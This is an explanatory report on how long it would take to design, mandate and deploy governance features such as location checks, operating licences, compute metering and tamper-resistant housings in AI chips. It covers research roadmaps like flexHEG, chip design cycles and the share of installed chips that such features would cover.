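# How long it takes to build governance features into the world's AI chips

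## AI chips, governance features and the installed base

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. A governance feature is a function in the chip, its firmware or attached hardware that lets someone verify or limit how people use the chip. It could, for instance, show that an exported chip is still in the country it went to, or stop a stolen chip from working. Interest in the idea grew after October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China without a reliable way to know where a chip went after its sale. Hardly any chips today have features that can withstand an owner who wants to defeat them. Chipmakers would have to develop those features, build them into new products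 and sell enough of the new products to outweigh the chips already in data centres, which takes years.

### The chips and the firms behind them

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Nearly all of that work is matrix multiplication, and an AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units that do the multiplications in parallel. Developers want many such chips because a model's performance improves fairly predictably with the amount of computation (compute) used to train it, a relationship called a scaling law. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute for the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over a decade, and that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

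One chip, or even a hundred, is too few to train the largest AI models. US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a single one running at full speed would need about 3,000 years for a run of that size, while a cluster of 100,000 would need about 12 days. The chips in such a cluster must constantly exchange results over very fast links, so developers have mostly trained large models inside one data centre or campus.

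Few firms make these chips. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the lithography machines that the most advanced factories depend on. A tally of the world's AI chips by the research group Epoch AI covered five vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A handful of allied governments could regulate all of these companies except Huawei, which is Chinese. Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule limited to them would not affect the chips in phones, cars or washing machines.

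### Three examples of a governance feature

Most proposals use the same few components. Firmware is low-level code that runs on a chip or board, and the manufacturer can update it after sale. A security module is a small dedicated processor on the chip that handles basic security tasks, such as checking that the firmware is genuine and up to date. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. The chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and is unaltered. Nvidia already offers a limited form of attestation. Its GPU monitoring software collects evidence about a chip's integrity and signs it with certificates stored on the device.

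Location verification combines attestation with timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. An owner can delay the replies, but this only makes the chip look further away, and a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a warning sign. Key theft is a worse problem. An owner who can read the chip's private key can copy it into a second chip in an approved data centre, which can then answer challenges in place of the first.

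The timed exchange of signals has compared well with the alternatives. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team had examined five categories of method, including video inspections, inventory software and several forms of geolocation. Only physical inspection and the timed exchange of signals met the team's requirements for accuracy and security, and in more than 10 million simulated scenarios physical inspection never detected more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method. Feldgoise also said that the signal method has serious limitations, but it is at least close to ready. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reports that a version that runs purely in software looks feasible and relatively cheap.

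An operating licence works like a prepaid electricity meter. A regulator or the manufacturer issues a signed file that entitles one chip to a set amount of work. A meter on the chip counts down as the chip runs, using clock cycles or some other measure that is hard to fake. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that cannot be rewritten, so the owner cannot forge a licence. Each licence also carries a rising serial number, which prevents reuse, and the identity number of one chip, which prevents sharing. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors, so there is a commercial precedent. A chip with a month's allowance left can keep working for a month after the regulator decides to cut it off. Shorter licences give the regulator tighter control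 but make more work for honest owners.

The third example, verified reporting of training compute, addresses a weakness in existing law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the EU, like other jurisdictions, has no independent technical means of checking the figures developers submit (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A chip with this feature would count its own operations and sign the total. The developer would pass the signed totals to the regulator, who would learn how much computation took place but nothing about the code or data.

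The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined cheat. He lists on-chip metering in general among the mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype. Even with better counters, a developer who trained a model on 50,000 chips could report accurate totals from only 20,000 of them. The regulator therefore has to know which chips took part in the run, and for this O'Gara and colleagues propose features that verify how many chips are wired together in a cluster.

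### Install first, decide later

The idea of putting such functions on all leading AI chips in advance goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in January 2024. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip was running valid, current firmware and, where a government required it, that the chip held a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

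The module would contain very little policy. Limits on use, reporting duties and licence terms would arrive later as firmware updates, and because the chip would not run on outdated firmware, an owner could not simply decline them. The proposal says that once governments have mandated the features, "they need not be used immediately". It reasons that hardware takes longer to change than software, so the hardware should be built before anyone knows exactly which policy will be needed. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that researchers cannot yet foresee which uses will turn out to be desirable, so it is useful to give governments tools that they remain free not to use.

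A dormant control in every chip also makes people uneasy about the scheme. The usual warning is the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption device with a back door through which officials could read private data. CNAS's follow-up working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), takes up the comparison. It does not advocate a licence that lets anyone switch a chip off at will, and suggests that issuing a licence could require the agreement of several parties, both companies and governments. This addresses part of the worry, but whoever controls renewal still holds considerable power over the chip's owner, and a buyer abroad has to trust that the terms will not change.

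Governance features also need to be stronger than commercial security features, which protect a chip's user against outsiders, because here the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed strengthening them in stages. The first would be firmware updates, as an extra precaution on exports to risky destinations. The second would be tamper-evident hardware, built to show inspectors signs of interference. The third would be tamper-proof hardware, built to withstand interference or disable the chip when it occurs, for places that inspectors cannot visit. They estimated that the technical work would take the leading firms 18 months to four years.

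### Why coverage matters

A governance feature has no effect on chips that lack it. The installed base is all AI chips in working use, measured here by computing power because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's performance as a multiple of the H100's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, cumulative capacity had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. This estimate is based on company accounts and analysts' reports, and it counts chips sold or delivered, some of which will have failed or never been plugged in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a figure of about 5 million H100-equivalents for Google, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total closer to 20 million.

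Coverage is the share of the installed base's computing power that carries a working governance feature. Turnover is the decline in older chips' share of the base as owners retire them and buy new ones. Lately, new purchases have contributed more to turnover than retirements have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's installed base tripled in 2025, so chips less than a year old would have made up about two-thirds of it by December.

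Even location tracking, the easiest governance feature to add, covers only a small share of AI chips. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps to establish where chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) puts the system's coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each of those counted as five H100s, they would make up about 3% of a stock equivalent to 15 million H100s. The software also doesn't provide the same assurance on every chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists it as compatible with three chip generations, of which only the newest two support cryptographic attestation.

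Partial coverage is enough for some purposes. A location check on an exported chip helps to enforce export controls on that chip, whatever chips are in data centres elsewhere. But a developer who wants to evade a limit on large training runs can move the work to chips without the feature. If coverage reached 90% of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5 million would be enough for fifteen clusters of 100,000 H100s. This calculation somewhat overstates the danger, since the uncovered chips would be older, would belong to many owners, and would have to be gathered and linked. But a single hidden cluster might be enough to break a treaty between rivals, each of whom has to be confident that the other is not cheating. The policies that require the most from governance features, such as verified limits on training, therefore need nearly complete coverage.

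A feature's lead time is the time from the start of work on it to a stated level of coverage, and it has four stages. Engineers first have to develop the feature and test it against attack. Designers then have to fit it into a chip generation before the design freeze, after which they can't add a function without delaying the product. Next, a government has to make the feature compulsory. The US Congress may be about to do this for location tracking or inventory monitoring on exported chips through the Chip Security Act, which *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, December 2026) reported was on course for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Finally, chips with the feature have to replace older ones until coverage reaches the stated level. The stages can overlap, since legislators can write a rule while engineers are still testing. A feature that needs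 only a firmware update doesn't have to wait for a new chip design and can reach chips already in use. O'Gara and colleagues rate such retrofits as especially valuable because the number of chips without governance features keeps growing while the work goes on.

The date of need is the date by which a policy or treaty would have to rely on the features. One question is how many years before that date a mandate has to start, given the lead time. Another is how AI timelines, the estimates of how soon AI of a stated, very high capability will exist, affect the case for starting now. If such AI is decades away, a government can wait and learn more, and most chips sold this year will be scrapped before anyone needs to govern them. But a programme that takes many years is useful only if it finishes before such AI exists. Whether long timelines strengthen or weaken the case for starting now depends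 on how long each of the four stretches takes.

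## Developing the feature

How long a governance feature takes to develop depends mostly on whom it has to work against. A location check meant to catch careless resellers can run as software on chips already in service. A limit on training that must hold against a rival government with the chips in its own buildings needs hardware that no one has publicly shown to work on an AI chip.

CNAS distinguished three settings by how hostile the chip's owner is. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little to gain from an attack or a lot to lose, like a cloud company that answers to a domestic regulator. A covertly adversarial owner is willing to cheat but has to hide it, like a state that has signed a treaty and wants its partners to keep believing that it complies. An openly adversarial owner doesn't try to hide its attacks, perhaps because it smuggled the chips. Inspections can deter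 a covertly adversarial owner but not an openly adversarial one, so chips held by the latter need protections that work without inspections.

### Software and firmware on existing chips

Software is the quickest option. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version built on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When a training job starts, keys built into the server's main processor and its AI chips sign a record of the software loaded, and another key signs the code and data that arrive later. The developer gives the full logs to an auditor, who checks them against the signatures. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such systems in 2025. In November 2023, Mithril and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with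 extreme risks, demonstrated the use of an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model (Wired, 2024).

A signed record shows that a certain program ran in the protected area, but the owner can still run something else outside it. Software can therefore verify past work but cannot enforce limits on future work. Researchers also sometimes find serious flaws in the protected areas that can be exploited without physical access. Nvidia's version, which extends the protection to its GPUs, was still an early-access release in April 2025 and worked only within a single server. Nvidia did not claim it would resist sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the system. For use between rival states, they see it as a stopgap to combine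 with intelligence work and extra sensors while engineers build something stronger.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a possible mathematical substitute for the hardware, let a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes such methods as still requiring far too much computation for AI workloads. It also warns that without security rooted in hardware, there are many cheap ways to undermine the monitoring.

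Firmware is harder to replace than ordinary software, because many chips already won't start with firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. A firmware update could therefore make a chip stop when its operating licence runs out, which software on the server can't do reliably. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining firmware and server software, so that a regulator renews the licence only after auditors have received evidence that past use followed the rules. That would give some control over future use without new hardware. Chips may already have the processors to run it, since each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small management cores, some with access to everything on the chip.

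A well-equipped attacker with the chip in hand can sometimes get past the firmware signature check, and a rival state's auditors can't easily confirm what proprietary firmware does. Outsiders can't deploy a firmware feature without the chip's maker, because the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed. Existing uses of these protections are less demanding than governance would be. Phone makers use them to keep out unapproved apps, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. CNAS estimated that developing and deploying on-chip mechanisms as a whole would take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one.

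### Housings that reveal or resist tampering

A tamper-evident housing only has to show that someone opened it, so it needs no battery and no means of disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect that engineers could adapt much of the technology from nuclear monitoring, including seals and round-the-clock cameras. Data centres usually have such cameras already. Specialists have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without an inspector noticing would be much harder.

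That is enough for many purposes if the owner cares about being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a result from cryptography to argue that a state has no incentive to cheat on a treaty when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty were ten times the expected gain, a detection chance of just over 10% would deter cheating. The weak point is the estimate of the gain. A government that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting lead over its rivals might accept almost any penalty, in which case even a high chance of detection wouldn't deter it.

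Tamper-proof hardware has to work even against an owner who no longer cares about being caught. If sensors inside the housing detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip before the intruder can get control. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell four small devices of this kind with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard for cryptographic hardware. There is no public record of anyone breaking them, though attackers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think that a nation state could probably compromise the best housings available, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

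Fitting such a housing to an AI chip raises problems that the makers of small security devices don't face. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The housing has to let that heat out without letting tools in, so it must either be a very thin layer under the cooling plate or enclose the cooler, with air or liquid passing through its wall. The sensors need a battery in case someone cuts the power. False alarms have to be very rare, because each one could destroy an expensive chip.

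A housing around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, since it doesn't have to fit the details of every new chip model. But it has to stay closed, which makes it hard to repair hardware that fails. If each chip had a 2% chance of needing repair in a given year, a sealed rack of 72 chips, the number in Nvidia's NVL72, would have about a 77% chance of at least one fault that year. Operators could install spare chips and leave the broken ones in place, but this works badly in some network layouts, such as the grids that connect Google's TPUs. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept an added cost of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it and 20% with high-level political backing.

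CNAS's range of 18 months to four years refers mainly to this physical hardening. Because the range covers both tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, its low end is not an estimate for a chip that can withstand attacks by a state. It also assumes committed work by the leading chip firms. Some later accounts quote longer figures, partly because they include more. Ansari gives six to eight years or more for the most critical mechanisms, but this adds CNAS's four years for the features to spread to its 18 months to four years for development. He also cites Petrie and colleagues' judgement that a high standard of physical security could take several years, which is consistent with the upper part of the CNAS range but hard to reconcile with the lower end.

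### The flexHEG roadmap

The most detailed plan is for a design called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Petrie and Aarne set it out in a study commissioned by ARIA, the UK government's agency for high-risk research. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip's activity and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure housing protects both the processor and the chip. The designers want the guarantee processor to be open-source and simple enough for rival governments to inspect, which is unrealistic for the AI chip itself. Changes to the rules would need signatures from an agreed number of parties.

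Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the path along which data enters and leaves the AI chip, where it can observe the traffic without relying on the chip's own reports. For example, to enforce a limit on training compute, each guarantee processor would keep a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with a running count of operations for each. It would send this list along with any data it sends, and the receiving processor would add any new entries to its own list and keep the higher count for any chip on both lists.

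Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received from B to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A correctly reports 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the traffic in such a cluster.

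A developer could still try to bring in the results of an earlier training run disguised as ordinary data. The system could require an auditor to vouch for the origin of outside data or, more crudely, impose a delay before anyone can use it. If the system capped each run at 10^26 operations and held outside data for three months between runs, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10^27 operations by chaining runs.

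The processors would also encrypt traffic, so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 exchanges up to 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours, so encrypting that traffic would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. The figure is about 0.5% for the slower connection to the rest of the data centre and 11% for the chip's own memory. Petrie and Aarne choose the component that handles the slower connection, called the network interface controller, partly because encryption there takes the least computation. The controller is also separate from the AI chip, and Amazon already replaces Nvidia's version with its own in some systems, so an outside team has some prospect of building a substitute.

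Their roadmap is for a large effort outside the chip firms, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million and four projects:

| Project | Work | Person-years | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident housing | Adapt existing seals, locks and cameras, and have attackers test the result | 2–10 | Deployable within 1–3 years |
| Guarantee processor | Assess existing network controllers, then design an open-source processor block | 2–4, then 10–40 | None |
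| Record of the computation | Create a language for describing workloads and ways to check the descriptions, then tools to translate chip code into it | About 20, plus about 4 | None |
| Automatic checks | Write programs that test the record against the rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones | None |

The figures add up to 52 to 92 person-years, though the last project is open-ended. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, labour would cost $13 million to $23 million. Making test chips, attack testing and integration would cost extra. A team of 30 could do the work in two to three years if every task ran in parallel, but not all of them can, because each project relies on the one before it. Teams could still start on standard equipment and add the security later.

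If the parts fit easily into existing data centres, Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within two to four years. Otherwise, the feature has to wait until chip designers build it into new products, which adds years. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. Two to four years from the date of their study is 2027 to 2029, so they could meet that goal only if work started immediately and everything went well.

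The roadmap also leaves out the hardest requirement, a housing that could withstand an openly hostile state. Its housing is tamper-evident, and Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority, partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect valuable models from theft. A housing that could withstand a hostile state would be a separate project, for which they give no budget or date. They think governments with access to classified research may be better placed to develop it.

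### Security blocks spread across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks among each chip's working circuits, instead of relying on a single heavily protected component. Each block controls something the chip needs to work, such as a switch that directs data one way or the other, and enforces its own operating licence. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises use, who returns a licence signed for that number. When the licensed allowance runs out, the block stops performing its function and the chip's results become useless.

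Each licence is issued for a new random number, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. The blocks hold only a public key, so there is no secret on the chip to steal. The main advantage is the number of blocks. An attacker would have to disable thousands of them on each chip without damaging the surrounding circuits, and then do the same on the next chip.

Petrie estimates the area by counting transistors. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus a small allowance for the rest of the block, that is roughly 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts the figure for a single block, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that defences against physical attack take up a lot of space. Even blocks three times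 as large would take up only 1.5% of the chip.

The extra design and testing are probably a bigger burden than the space the blocks take up. A faulty block could stop an honest owner's chip from working, and engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks without slowing the surrounding circuits. The random numbers also have to leave the data centre before a licence can come back. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes, which corresponds to roughly a thousand blocks. Ten thousand blocks would send 16 times as much, and some operators of isolated data centres may object to either amount.

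Petrie designed the blocks mainly to resist a secret private project that has about a billion dollars and is trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. His more ambitious test is whether they could resist an openly hostile state. He offers the design as an option for the next generation of chips, but acknowledges that it needs substantial help from the leading chip designers. He reports no prototype.

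### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari places 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale, adapted from the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use to rate progress from a basic idea to a proven product. His top category, "currently deployable", requires a working prototype or a system already in production. This category includes cloud companies' billing records, monitoring of a data centre's electricity use and physical inspection. Location checks in software and registries of chips are "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. The next category, "requires R&D", covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, including on-chip metering, flexHEG and off-switches built into the chip. The last category is speculative. It includes requiring several governments to sign before a large training run can start, because nobody has built a version of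 this.

The least mature mechanisms are largely those that a treaty would need most. Ansari names six as the core of a verification system for a multilateral agreement. Four of them, on-chip metering, flexHEG, built-in off-switches and proof of training, are in the research category. In proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of a model as it learns, and an inspector later reruns parts of the process to confirm that they match. The other two, physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment and factories, are already available or close to it. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors, though this would take more labour and leave gaps between visits.

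Ansari also argues against demanding perfect protection. He thinks existing techniques, properly applied, should deal with most cheating by commercial firms, and that against well-funded private groups it is enough to make an attack cost more than compliance. A state's laboratories can defeat the protection on an individual chip, but doing this thousands of times would be uneconomic even for a state. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run. He recommends the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which an attack should leave evidence that someone will later find. This favours the tamper-evident housing, and therefore the shorter development times.

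He based his ratings on his own reading of published work, without surveying experts, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings don't include dates, so a mechanism that requires R&D could be two years from use or ten.

### Prototypes, money and the value of the estimates

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, predicted that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the parts of the design between 2 and 6 on the nine-level scale and aimed to bring them all to 7 or above by the end of the effort. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated flexHEG or the scattered security blocks, or tested them against physical attack. He relied on open sources and acknowledged that chip firms or intelligence agencies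 may have got further in private.

Some pieces exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. These measurements are useful for checking other evidence, but the prototype is far from the full design. Customers already have Nvidia chips with commercial security functions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, proposes avoiding the need for new chips by having operators add equipment to existing servers, in principle using off-the-shelf parts. This approach would need guards, access controls and inspectors to make sure the equipment stays correctly wired.

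Work on flexHEG has not clearly stalled. The 2024 forecast depended on a consolidated effort, but the memo only invited teams to express interest. It said funders were expected to open calls soon and offered no money itself. ARIA then paid for the study behind the roadmap, whose budget of $10 million to $100 million was only a recommendation. The missed date is therefore weak evidence about how difficult the engineering is. It does show that a schedule counted from the start of work is little help in predicting a completion date until someone funds the work.

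The estimates also come from a small, overlapping group. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the flexHEG roadmap, Petrie co-wrote the roadmap and designed the security blocks, and Ansari took his development times from CNAS. Agreement between the estimates therefore adds little confidence. They are judgements by researchers outside the chip industry, who had no completed project to measure against. O'Gara and colleagues list the lead time to large-scale use and protection against state-level attackers among the questions that still need investigation.

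Nvidia's protected computing is the closest thing to a test. Nvidia announced the H100 with this feature in 2022, had commercial reasons to finish it, and didn't need permission to change its own chips. Three years later, the early-access version still covered only a single server, while large training runs use thousands. A governance feature would need to work across that many servers and withstand attacks by the chips' owner, which Nvidia wasn't attempting. This suggests that the lower end of the CNAS range is the time needed to build a limited first version.

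All of the stronger designs need the chip firms' cooperation, which CNAS assumes. Under the flexHEG roadmap, outsiders could do the research, but data-centre operators or chip designers would still have to install the result. To secure cooperation, CNAS proposed that the US government promise firms future access to export markets if they build specified security features. The promise would cost the Treasury nothing, but it would have to stay credible for as long as the work lasts. A firm that has seen export rules change every year or so might hesitate to spend four years on development in reliance on that promise.

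## Designing the feature into a chip generation

Designers stop accepting new functions long before a chip goes on sale, so even a working governance feature can only go into chips that are still early enough in development. Nvidia launches new AI chips every year because it works on several at once, but each takes roughly three years to design and bring into volume production. A new hardware function that governments required in 2027 would probably miss everything Nvidia has scheduled for 2027 and 2028.

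### From architecture to volume production

The work starts with the architecture. Architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how fast its links to other chips will run and how much power it may draw, and they divide the silicon among the chip's functions. This takes around six months to a year for a leading AI chip. A new function is easiest to add at this stage, because no finished work has to be redone to fit it in.

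Detailed design and verification take another 12 to 18 months. Engineers describe each block of the chip in a language that resembles computer code, and other engineers simulate the blocks, separately and together, to find mistakes before manufacturing. Nobody can patch a circuit after sale, so verification often takes more work than design. Meanwhile, a physical design team decides where billions of transistors will go and checks that signals can cross the chip in time.

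At tape-out, the designers hand the finished layout to the factory. The factory makes masks, which are plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and uses light to transfer the patterns onto silicon wafers. The first wafers take three to four months. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory chips, adds about a month.

Engineers then test these first chips, known as first silicon. They can fix some faults with firmware, but others need new masks. Designers scatter spare transistors around the chip so that a small fix may require changing only the wiring, which the factory adds last. A fault in the transistors themselves means starting again with blank wafers. Testing and correction take three to six months if nothing serious turns up. Raising output takes another three to six months, while server makers build and test complete systems.

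These durations add up to 28 to 47 months, including 10 to 17 months after tape-out. They are rules of thumb, and firms overlap the stages where they can. Chip firms publish little about their schedules, but we can check the later stages against Nvidia's statements to investors. In August 2025 Nvidia said that the chips for Rubin, its newest generation, were already at the factory. The first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Rubin therefore took at least 11 months to go from tape-out to production shipments, and Nvidia called the launch the fastest in its history.

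Less is public about the earlier stages. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), Nvidia first named Rubin in June 2024. That was more than two years before the chip shipped. Firms rarely name a chip before starting work on it, so the whole cycle takes at least two years. Microsoft's first AI chip, the Maia 100, took longer. The Decoder reports that development began in 2019, and Microsoft announced the chip in late 2023. But Microsoft was new to AI chips and had originally designed the Maia 100 for image processing, so Nvidia can probably work faster.

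### Where the design freeze falls

The design freeze comes earlier for larger new functions. Designers can sometimes add a small function as late as a few months before tape-out if it is built from blocks they have used before. A large one has to be in the plan by the end of the architecture stage, which is 22 to 35 months before volume production, based on the durations above.

Most of the stronger governance features are large in this sense, even when they take up little silicon. An operating licence needs a meter that the owner can't falsify, a connection to a circuit that the chip can't run without, and secure storage for keys. The factory has to load an identity into each chip during testing and keep a record of it. Verification engineers have to show that the licensing circuitry never stops an honest owner's chip, and security testers have to attack it.

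Petrie and Aarne give two reasons to put the feature on the main chip despite this difficulty. Signals that stay inside the chip are much harder for an attacker to alter. And because the feature is on the same masks as the rest of the chip, nobody in the supply chain can divert some chips before a separate security part is added. The drawback is that the feature has to be ready by the design freeze of the most complicated component in the system.

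Adding features late can delay a chip. While Microsoft was developing its second AI chip, code-named Braga, its major partner OpenAI asked for new features. The changes made the chip unstable in simulation, according to TechSpot, which drew on a report by The Information. Tom's Hardware reports that they set the chip back several months. Microsoft kept the original deadline, and some teams reportedly lost a fifth of their members under the pressure. In total the chip slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025).

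The evidence is second-hand, from unnamed people on the project who also blamed staff shortages and turnover, so the late features account for only part of the six months. Microsoft finished the chip and sells time on it as the Maia 200. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes the chip as already in service. A firm can make a late change if it accepts the delay.

A change after tape-out can delay a chip even when it adds no features. In 2024 Nvidia had to alter a mask for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, because a flaw was lowering its yield, the share of chips that come out of the factory working. Quartz reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter of the company's financial year. Nvidia shipped only samples that quarter and scheduled the production ramp for the fourth, according to the finance chief's commentary quoted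 in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*.

The Information had reported a delay of three months or more. Fortune (2024) noted that the new dates were still in the second half of the year, as Nvidia had promised, though late in it. Huang said that the fix required no functional changes. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* quotes him explaining that a Blackwell computer needed seven new chips, all of which had to enter production at the same time. Adding a function at that stage would have meant redoing the design and verification as well as the mask, and might have held up the other six chips.

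The lost sales matter far more than the engineering cost. A full set of masks for a leading chip costs tens of millions of dollars, while Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. A late requirement that delayed Rubin by three months would have postponed revenue on that scale for Nvidia, although customers would have bought some older chips in the meantime. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to resist a requirement that arrives after the freeze, even if the feature adds only a dollar or two to the cost of each chip.

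### Why yearly launches don't shorten the wait

A firm that launches a chip every year and takes three years to develop each has about three in progress at any time. While the factory increases production of one chip, engineers are verifying the next and architects are planning the one after that. A requirement issued today can change only the designs that are not yet final.

Microsoft, for example, planned Braga and two other successors to the Maia 100 together, with launches due in 2025, 2026 and 2027. A firm can also launch more often without designing faster by having two teams work alternately. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) concludes that Nvidia has cut its development cycle for general-purpose processors from four years to two, "probably by introducing a new design team", but a second team could halve the gap between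 launches even if each design still took four years.

Nvidia releases a new AI chip architecture about every two years and sells an enlarged version of it in the year between. Rubin came out in 2026, and Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will combine four compute chiplets (separately made pieces of silicon joined in one package) with a terabyte of memory. Engineers can finish an update like this sooner because it reuses much of the earlier design. A governance feature that requires changes to many parts of the chip therefore fits better into a new architecture.

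### What a requirement made in 2027 could reach

At its developer conference in March 2026, Nvidia confirmed its plans up to 2028, when it expects to launch a new architecture called Feynman. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the roadmap was on track. Nvidia doesn't publish its freeze dates, so the design stages in this table are inferences from Rubin's schedule. The last two rows go beyond what Nvidia has announced.

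| Chip | Expected launch | Likely stage in early 2027 | Room for a new hardware function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Shipping since 2026 | Volume production | None |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | At or past tape-out | None |
| Rubin for scientific simulation | 2028 | Detailed design | Little |
| Feynman | 2028 | Detailed design and verification | A small one, with a risk of delay |
| Feynman update | About 2029 | Early design | A moderate one |
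| Next architecture | About 2030 | Early planning | A large one |

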